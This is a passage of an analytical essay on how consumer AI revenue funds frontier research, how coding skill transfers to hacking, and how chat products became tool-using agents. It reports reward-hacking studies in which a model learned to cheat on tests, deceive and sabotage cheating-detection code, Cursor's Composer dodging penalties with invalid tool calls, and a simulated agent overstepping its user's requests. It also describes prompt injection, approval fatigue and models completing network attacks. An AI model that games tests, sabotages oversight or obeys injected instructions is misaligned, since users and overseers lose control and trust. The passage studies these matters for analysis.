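| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Left for research | −0.97 | −1.73 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was equal to 68% of its research spending, but some of that revenue had to pay for running its service. The remaining $5.57 billion was less than the company spent on sales, marketing and administration, so by this calculation customers paid for none of the research. That may be too strict, because some of the marketing was an investment in future customers. But even with no spending on sales, marketing or administration, revenue would have covered only 29% of the research.

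Investors filled the gap, and they still do. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

### How users attract investors

Users who pay nothing can still help a company fund research, because investors will buy its shares for the profit they expect those users to bring later. Suppose a company has 900 million free users, and investors expect it eventually to make $10 a year in profit from each, or $9 billion in total. If they value the company at 20 times its expected yearly profit, the free users add $180 billion to its value. Selling new shares worth a tenth of that would raise $18 billion, almost as much as OpenAI spent on research in 2025.

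Friar writes that as people use ChatGPT out of habit, OpenAI's income becomes more predictable and supports long-term investment. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company has favoured annualized revenue when justifying its spending, which has annoyed investors who want a clearer picture.

But a large audience doesn't guarantee that investors will invest. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That same week, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its target valuation, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Its annualized revenue had stayed at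 about $50 billion for two months, and the company expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the year. In a memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it was not about to run out of money. Most of the $130 billion presumably came from investors, since OpenAI has spent far more than it has earned.

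### What the research money buys

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on compute to run models for users and $5 billion on compute for research and development. It also estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, counting only the final training run for each model.

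The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI put its training at 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With values near the middle of those ranges,

*cost = chips × days × 24 hours × hourly price = 70,000 × 128 × 24 × $2 ≈ $430 million*

Even with the highest value for all three, the cost is about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The other models needed less compute. So most of the research compute went to other things, such as experiments, trial runs for the final training, and models that OpenAI never released.

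Epoch AI's estimate has some weak points. The totals come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how much of the research cost belonged to 2024, and settled on $2 billion. Even if the right figure was $1 billion, the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 would be only 30% of the total.

A final training run produces one model, but a developer can use what it learns from an experiment in every later model. An experiment may show, for example, that a certain mixture of data or a new way of calculating rewards works better. A student's subscription might therefore help pay for an experiment that improves a model used to discover drugs or attack computer networks.

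Safeguards on user data don't affect the use of consumer revenue to fund research. A subscriber who opts out of training pays the same price as one who doesn't. An order like the one against Everalbum can make a company delete models trained on users' photos, but it doesn't cover models funded by those users' subscriptions.

### A frontier company with few consumers

Anthropic reached the frontier with a much smaller consumer business. It disclosed its finances in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But the research firm Emarketer forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026,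 compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT (MediaPost, *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*).

The prospectus doesn't report consumer revenue separately, but figures from an amended version, collected in Sacra's *Anthropic*, suggest it is small. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the number of these large customers at more than 11,900, up from 950 a year earlier. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions. Some subscribers were businesses, so individuals' subscriptions must have brought in less than 21%.

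These customers come much closer to paying for the research. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in those nine months and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, so revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs, including research. OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its operating costs in 2025 and, using the adjusted loss, about 48% in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, but this accounting difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

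Anthropic also needed investors before it had enough customers. Its first funding round, $124 million in 2021, paid for research two years before its first commercial sales. In the first quarter of 2025, its computing costs were still two and a half times its revenue. By June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held $132 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little of its investors' money.

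So a developer doesn't need a mass audience to finance frontier research. But we can't tell from Anthropic's history what would have happened without consumer AI, because the company raised nearly all its money after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such products. Some consumer money also reaches Anthropic indirectly. Rijo points out that Anthropic sells no advertisements, but that Google and Amazon, which own stakes in it and supply much of its compute, run two of the world's largest advertising businesses. Both companies have other income too, so nobody can say how much of their investment came from advertising.

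Selling to businesses also affects what a company researches. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so the company has to keep improving the skills that businesses pay for. One of these is coding, which is closely related to hacking. A company that earned its revenue from companion chats would have less reason to focus on coding.

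### Have businesses overtaken consumers at OpenAI?

OpenAI has also shifted toward business revenue. At a conference on 4 November, Brockman said that business customers now supplied most of the company's revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The Chinese news brief *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) reports that business sales overtook consumer sales in the third quarter. By one measure reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026.

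OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its full accounts, so the claim rests on Brockman's word, but other figures allow a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that Brockman also said the business side had doubled in the third quarter. Total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. If consumer revenue didn't change and business revenue doubled, it rose from $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or about two thirds of the total. Businesses would have supplied less than half only if consumer revenue had grown by more than 19% in three months.

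The number of subscribers provides a second check on Brockman's statement. Advertising brings in about $3 billion of the $50 billion in annualized revenue, so for consumers to supply half the total, the 100 million paying users would have to spend $22 billion a year, or about $18 a month each. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, but OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan, and some of the 100 million may be employees whose companies pay. Brockman's statement is therefore plausible, though consumers could still supply close to half of revenue.

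If the average payment is between $10 and $18 a month, consumers bring OpenAI $15–25 billion a year, including advertising. That is more than the company's entire revenue in 2025. Consumers now pay OpenAI more than ever but make up a smaller share of its revenue, much as gamers did at Nvidia. The size of its consumer base may also still help OpenAI with investors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, names the consumer business as a possible advantage over Anthropic.

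Consumers thus seem to have been OpenAI's main source of revenue for about three and a half years, from the first ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2023 to the summer of 2026. In 2024 and 2025, at least, that revenue didn't cover the company's other costs, let alone research. ChatGPT's popularity probably helped research more by attracting investors and by introducing the product to people who later used it at work. Friar says students and parents took it up first, and workers brought it into their jobs afterwards. If ChatGPT's consumers all left now, OpenAI would lose a large part of its income and much of its appeal to investors, but Anthropic could continue its research with money from businesses.

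## Do skills learned on harmless tasks carry over to dangerous ones?

Skills can transfer from coding to hacking because the two share many sub-skills. A programmer repairing a booking website and a hacker attacking it both have to read someone else's code, guess where the fault is, test the guess and keep track of what has failed. Training a model on repairs adjusts the weights it uses for these steps, and the model still has those weights when a user asks it to attack a website.

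A small improvement in shared sub-skills can make a large difference to long tasks. If every step of a task has to succeed,

*chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)*

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real agents can often retry a failed step, but they show how a skill can seem absent in one model and fairly reliable in the next, even if nobody trained the model on that skill.

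### Fixing a bug and exploiting it

Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length. A longer name overwrites whatever the program has stored next to that space. An engineer who wants to fix this bug and an attacker who wants to exploit it both first have to notice the missing check, find an input that triggers the bug, and run the program to confirm that something goes wrong. The engineer then adds the check and makes sure ordinary names still work. The attacker has to use the bug to take control of the program, which is usually much harder because modern software has defences against it.

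Practice at fixing bugs teaches only part of what an attacker needs. In March 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Opus 4.6 model as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Working alone, the model almost never managed to turn a vulnerability into a working attack.

A month later, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that produced working exploits far more often than Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in part of the Firefox browser and that Firefox's maker had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was repeated. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated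 programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees the same trend across the industry.

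Anthropic is in the best position to know how it trained its own model, and its explanation is plausible. But even without explicit training in hacking, a model can learn about it from public code and web pages, which include fixes for old vulnerabilities, security textbooks and detailed accounts of famous attacks. Some of Mythos Preview's ability may come from this material instead of from harmless coding practice. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the coding practice, and Carlini and colleagues report no such comparison. The Chinese developer Moonshot did remove cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model kept most of its score on a hacking test.

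### How large was the jump?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting Mythos Preview as remarkable, so an outside review is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

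Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But companies were also searching much harder than before, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use of its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

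We would expect this pattern if earlier models had already learned the skills that repair and attack share, and Mythos Preview then became good enough for the harder steps that only an attacker needs. Epoch AI did not investigate the cause. Comparing the model's lead in hacking with its lead in general reasoning could help. If it were seven months ahead in hacking but only one month ahead in everything else, general progress would be a less convincing explanation for its hacking ability.

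### The UK institute's test networks

AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

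AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, follows many recommended security practices and has no planted way in. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a user account, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. It gets this goal but no advice on how to reach it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still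 fail sometimes. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions from AISI's technical report that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The software had no updates from September 2026 or later. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network also had no cloud services, which most real organizations use.

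GPT-6 Astra was less successful against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "elite" category.

On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. Programmers use the same skills to track down obscure bugs, so the results are consistent with transfer from coding. But AISI did not measure which part of the models' training taught them these skills.

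### From Snake to mathematics

Researchers can isolate the cause by training copies of a small model in different ways. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-weight model that handles text and images, on the arcade game Snake. The model received a picture and a description of a board with two snakes and had to name the best and worst next moves. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format. The training included no worked solutions, equations or diagrams.

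The researchers then tested the model on mathematics, on geometry, and on arithmetic about pictures of blocks. They repeated the experiment with several changes to the training:

| Training | Mathematics, % | Geometry, % | Blocks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
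| Snake, by copying answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

Playing Snake helped the model a lot with blocks and geometry, but much less with mathematics. Most of the gain in mathematics also depended on hints that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for the prompt. One hint was to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without such hints, the gain shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3.

Training with random answers produced almost no benefit, so the model needed correct feedback, not just more training. Training the model to copy answers from the same game data, instead of using reinforcement learning, lowered its mathematics score by nearly ten points and its geometry score by nearly thirteen. A harmless task can therefore strengthen or damage an unrelated skill, depending on how the developer trains the model.

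Adding a second game, in which the model judged how far an object had been turned, raised its mathematics score to 50.6% and its geometry score to 57.1%. On college-level questions from six fields, including medicine, its score rose from 45.7% to 47.7%. The model also nearly doubled its total score on seven Atari games it had not trained on, but 70% of that gain came from Ms. Pac-Man. It did no better at Pong, and its score at Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

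*SPIRAL* (2025) tested a similar idea with text-based games. A model with 4 billion weights played Kuhn poker, a simple three-card version of poker, against itself and received a reward for winning. Its average score in mathematics rose by about nine percentage points, though it had seen no mathematics problems during this training. Some of that gain may have come from learning to reason at length and give a clear answer, because the researchers had started from a base model, which had been through pre-training but had little practice at answering questions. The gain was only about two points when they started from a model that another developer had already trained to reason. The project's funders included both a companion-chat company, Character.AI, and two US military research bodies, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

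Skills also carry over from one game to another. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that works out a game's rules and uses them to plan its moves. After training on Minesweeper, the agent learned to play Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, with no further change to its model's weights. Training on Frozen Lake likewise enabled it to learn Minesweeper. The paper contrasts this with conventional reinforcement learning, which often fails when the game changes.

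### What practice at mathematics improves

If games can improve a model's mathematics, training on mathematics might improve its other skills. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics, testing them on science questions, coding, planning, logic, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as ordinary conversation. Some had also improved at these tasks, but others had not.

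The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some. This matches the result for Snake. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning the model can already produce, so it changes the model less than training it to copy someone else's text does.

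Whether a skill carries over also depends on what the model learned in pre-training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of task. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training tasks came from other fields, but they improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they were trained on those tasks directly. Pre-training data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so in those fields the models probably only needed to get better at using what they had already learned.

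Hacking is closer to coding than to logic puzzles, because pre-training covers it well and it shares many steps with ordinary programming. Large transfer to hacking is therefore more plausible from coding than from Snake. But none of these experiments tested a dangerous skill, and they used models far smaller than Mythos Preview.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaFold

Some game-playing systems led to serious applications even though developers didn't reuse the trained models. In 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had learned first from about 30 million positions in games people had played online, and then by playing against itself.

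DeepMind began working on proteins the same year. Its AlphaFold system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which helps researchers study diseases and develop drugs. By 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

AlphaGo's weights would have been useless for predicting protein structures, since they had been trained to judge Go positions. DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly on protein structures that scientists had already measured, rather than through the self-play used for AlphaGo. The clearest link between the projects is the people. David Silver, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Demis Hassabis co-wrote both the AlphaGo paper and the main AlphaFold paper. DeepMind also had Google's money and chips for both projects, and AlphaGo's fame probably helped it recruit. AlphaGo's method carried over more directly to AlphaTensor,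 a 2022 system that looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. DeepMind turned the problem into a single-player game and trained a new network on it with a successor of AlphaGo's method.

OpenAI's best-known game was Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for territory. Its system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in 2019. OpenAI trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the model can move in one update. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one:

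*ratio = new P(action) ÷ old P(action)*

With a typical limit of 20%, training stops rewarding a further increase once the ratio for a good action reaches 1.2. If the model chose a good move 10% of the time, training doesn't reward raising that above 12% in one update. This stops a few lucky games from changing the model too much.

OpenAI later used PPO to train language models on human preferences, including InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model's action was a piece of text, and the reward came from a second model that had learned which answers people preferred. The Dota model could not be used for this because its input was numbers describing the game, and it could not process sentences. OpenAI did reuse the training software to teach a robot hand to turn a block. Jakub Pachocki, who led the research on OpenAI Five, later led the development of GPT-4.

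Dota was probably not essential to training models on human preferences. OpenAI had first tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and its researchers were already experimenting with human preferences in 2017, two years before its Dota system beat the champions. The game mainly gave OpenAI experience in running reinforcement learning at very large scale. That experience carried over, as NtechLab's did when it moved from FindFace to Moscow's cameras, and limiting the use of the Dota model would not have prevented this.

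### Unwanted traits

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, praised dictators or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did this.

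The researchers also trained a copy on the same insecure code, but with requests that explained it was for a computer security class. That copy showed almost none of the wider change, so writing insecure code was not enough to cause it. The likely explanation is that hiding a flaw from someone who asked for help is typical of a malicious character, and fine-tuning made that character more likely in every conversation. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change after training on bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports.

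These researchers chose harmful examples deliberately, whereas a company training a consumer product would normally try to filter them out. Cheating on ordinary tasks is a more realistic danger because models can discover it on their own, as Cursor's Composer did when it learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested what such cheating can lead to. The researchers gave a model documents on how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to cooperate with attackers. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

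Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of the wider change in its behavior, though the model still cheated. Ordinary safety training on chats worked less well. The model then behaved properly in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A company that tested such a model only in chat could therefore give it tools without noticing the problem.

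## How did chat products gain the ability to act?

A language model only produces output such as text, so developers have to connect that output to other software for the model to act. They usually do this with a loop. The software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format instead of an ordinary answer. A separate program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, usually as text. The model then reads the conversation again and writes either another request or a final answer.

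### One loop, two jobs

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking the product to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". In a simplified version of this errand, the model's first request might be

*search_shop(item = "salmon fillets", quantity = 4)*

The result shows that the shop has only two salmon fillets but plenty of trout. The model requests trout instead, then moves on to the rice and miso. When the basket is full, the program pauses and asks the user to approve the payment. Only the program has direct access to the shop and the bank card, which makes it a natural place to put permission checks.

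Now suppose the tools are *read_log*, *delete_file* and *restart_service*, and the user reports that a website is down. The model reads the log, finds that the disk is full, requests the deletion of some old files, restarts the site and checks that it loads. The code that runs the loop can stay the same. But a mistake can do far more harm than buying the wrong fish for breakfast, because deleting the wrong files could destroy a company's customer records.

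New tools don't give a model the skill to use them well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a hacking test in which OpenAI swapped the agent's tools for a command line with standard attack tools and asked it to break into the simulated network of an online retailer. The agent performed about as well as the older o3 model, and neither could complete the attack alone or with hints. In late 2026, OpenAI's Astra models took over the UK institute's hardest test network. The loop had existed for years by then, but the models had become much better at using it.

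Companies already use the loop for different jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' software. The calls included restaurant reservations, repairs to live web applications and searches of patients' medical records, though some may have been simulations. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, so programmers had their own reasons to develop agents, and tool use would probably have advanced without consumer demand.

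### From plug-ins to background work

Chat products gained their tools over about two and a half years. The table gives an early major release of each.

| Addition | Date and product | Convenience it offered | Permission it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing and plug-ins | March 2023, ChatGPT | Current information, travel and grocery services in the chat | To send requests to outside services |
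| Code execution | July 2023, ChatGPT for subscribers | Analysing a spreadsheet without programming | To run code on uploaded files in an isolated environment |
| Memory | February 2024, ChatGPT | No need to repeat preferences | To keep facts between conversations |
| Desktop control | October 2024, Claude for developers | Using ordinary programs without a special connection | To see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard |
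| Model Context Protocol | November 2024, Anthropic | One standard way to connect many services | To reach the files and accounts a user connects |
| Long background tasks | February 2025, ChatGPT's deep research | A research report without hours of reading | To work unattended for up to half an hour |
| Payments | September 2025, ChatGPT | Buying without leaving the chat | To pass on payment details once the user confirms |

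In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a consumer product that could click and type on websites in a browser. That July, ChatGPT agent combined Operator with deep research and added a command line and connectors, which link ChatGPT to accounts such as Gmail. A user could log in to a website and let the agent continue, or schedule a finished task to repeat every week.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the clearest example of low-stakes and high-stakes products sharing the same connecting software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) explains that an application requests a list of tools from an MCP server and then calls the ones it needs. The server might provide recipes or a company's financial records. An agent can discover new tools mid-task, and no central authority checks that their descriptions are accurate. But Anthropic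 intended MCP for developers and business systems from the start, so it isn't an example of consumer software later moving into high-stakes work.

By August 2026, ordinary chats and specialized agents ran on closely related models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6, while ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex kept the July versions. People also spend much longer with agents than a short task like shopping would take. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it.

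### A consumer product with "High" biological capability

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product to receive this classification. A model meets the threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but chose to be cautious because earlier models were already close. The system card notes that "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" in isolation, but together such increases can take a model over the threshold.

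The agent's ability to search the web seems to have been part of the reason. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the agent was about as good as o3 at tasks that didn't require combining many sources, and better at those that did. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. Other experts thought the agent could do days of research in minutes, but also found errors that could set someone with some experience back by months.

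The agent also needs to combine information from many websites to plan a holiday well, so OpenAI couldn't remove that ability without making the product much worse. We can therefore infer very little about what a model can do from the fact that it's sold to consumers. Most subscribers want help with ordinary things, but a popular consumer product also reaches more of the few people who want to cause harm. OpenAI gave "broader user reach" as one reason the agent's overall risk was higher than that of its predecessors.

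OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification. In its August 2026 update, it treated both new ChatGPT models, including the default for free users, as High in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. The classification triggers extra safeguards, so the safety of a free chat product now depends partly on how well those safeguards work.

### What builds up besides skill

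An agent becomes more useful as its user connects more accounts, even if the model stays the same. The connections can remain after a task ends, so someone who linked their email to find a flight confirmation may still have it linked when they ask for something unrelated.

Completed tasks also leave logs of what the user wanted, which tools the model called, what they returned and whether the user accepted the result. These logs are more useful for training an agent than ordinary chats because they record the consequences of each action. Cursor already trains its coding agent on live use, though this isn't evidence that other companies do the same.

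Companies may also relax their own restrictions. At launch, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT agent's memory, limited the command line's internet access and made users watch while the agent worked in their email or bank account. It said it might "revisit this in the future" for each restriction. Anthropic argues that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work typically lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause.

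### Do people keep checking?

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who don't trust the product stop using it.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users watching for problems instead of approving every step. But people most often interrupted to add missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). This shows that people notice when work is going badly but might still miss a harmful action that looks like part of the job.

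In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study didn't measure its quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but no deterioration in the language of their comments.

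In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 34% of 107 programmers said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved them by default. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate among Claude Code users. Most of those requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness. But even careful users can struggle to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

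People can approve too many of an agent's actions even without months of practice. Yan asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

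The agent attempted seven excessive actions with each of that group's 35 members, or 245 in total. Of these, 148 went ahead, including 133 that participants had personally approved. Another group, which had to approve every action, blocked about 20 percentage points more but still let through around 40%. Fatigue from long use can't explain this. The participants may not have noticed that the actions were excessive, or may not have minded in a simulation.

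### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

When an agent opens a web page, the page's text enters the same conversation as the user's request. An attacker can put instructions on the page, perhaps where people can't see them, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. This is called prompt injection. Attackers can also put such instructions in documents and emails.

A hidden instruction can make a model that only reads give a wrong answer, but it can make an agent with tools do more damage. OpenAI warns that such an agent could share private data from a connected account or take a harmful action on a site where the user has logged in. The grocery errand becomes riskier if the agent can also read the user's email, because a malicious product page could direct it to messages unrelated to shopping.

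OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT agent's model resisted such attacks:

| Test | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% |
| Making the agent fetch data and send it out | 67% |

On the last two tests, an o3 version of the older Operator had done better, at 80% and 75%. These tests covered only the model, not the product's monitors and filters, and some used attacks that testers had designed to be difficult. Real attacks might succeed less often. But even a low failure rate matters in a popular product. If 100,000 agents visited a malicious page and resisted it 99.5% of the time, 500 would follow its instructions.

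Asking the user for confirmation can stop an attack at the last moment. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before every financial transaction. But this protects people only if they read and understand the request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear users down with requests or give them a harmless-looking summary of a dangerous action.

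### The Binance theft

Attackers can also hijack an agent by taking over the computer of someone who is allowed to use it. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's investigation, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the hackers compromised an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems used by two wallet developers. They stole the money nine days later.

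Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, traces the attack to June, when another engineer tried to install an AI coding tool. By Landymore's account, the engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary tool for installing software, so the headline overstates AI's role in that first step.

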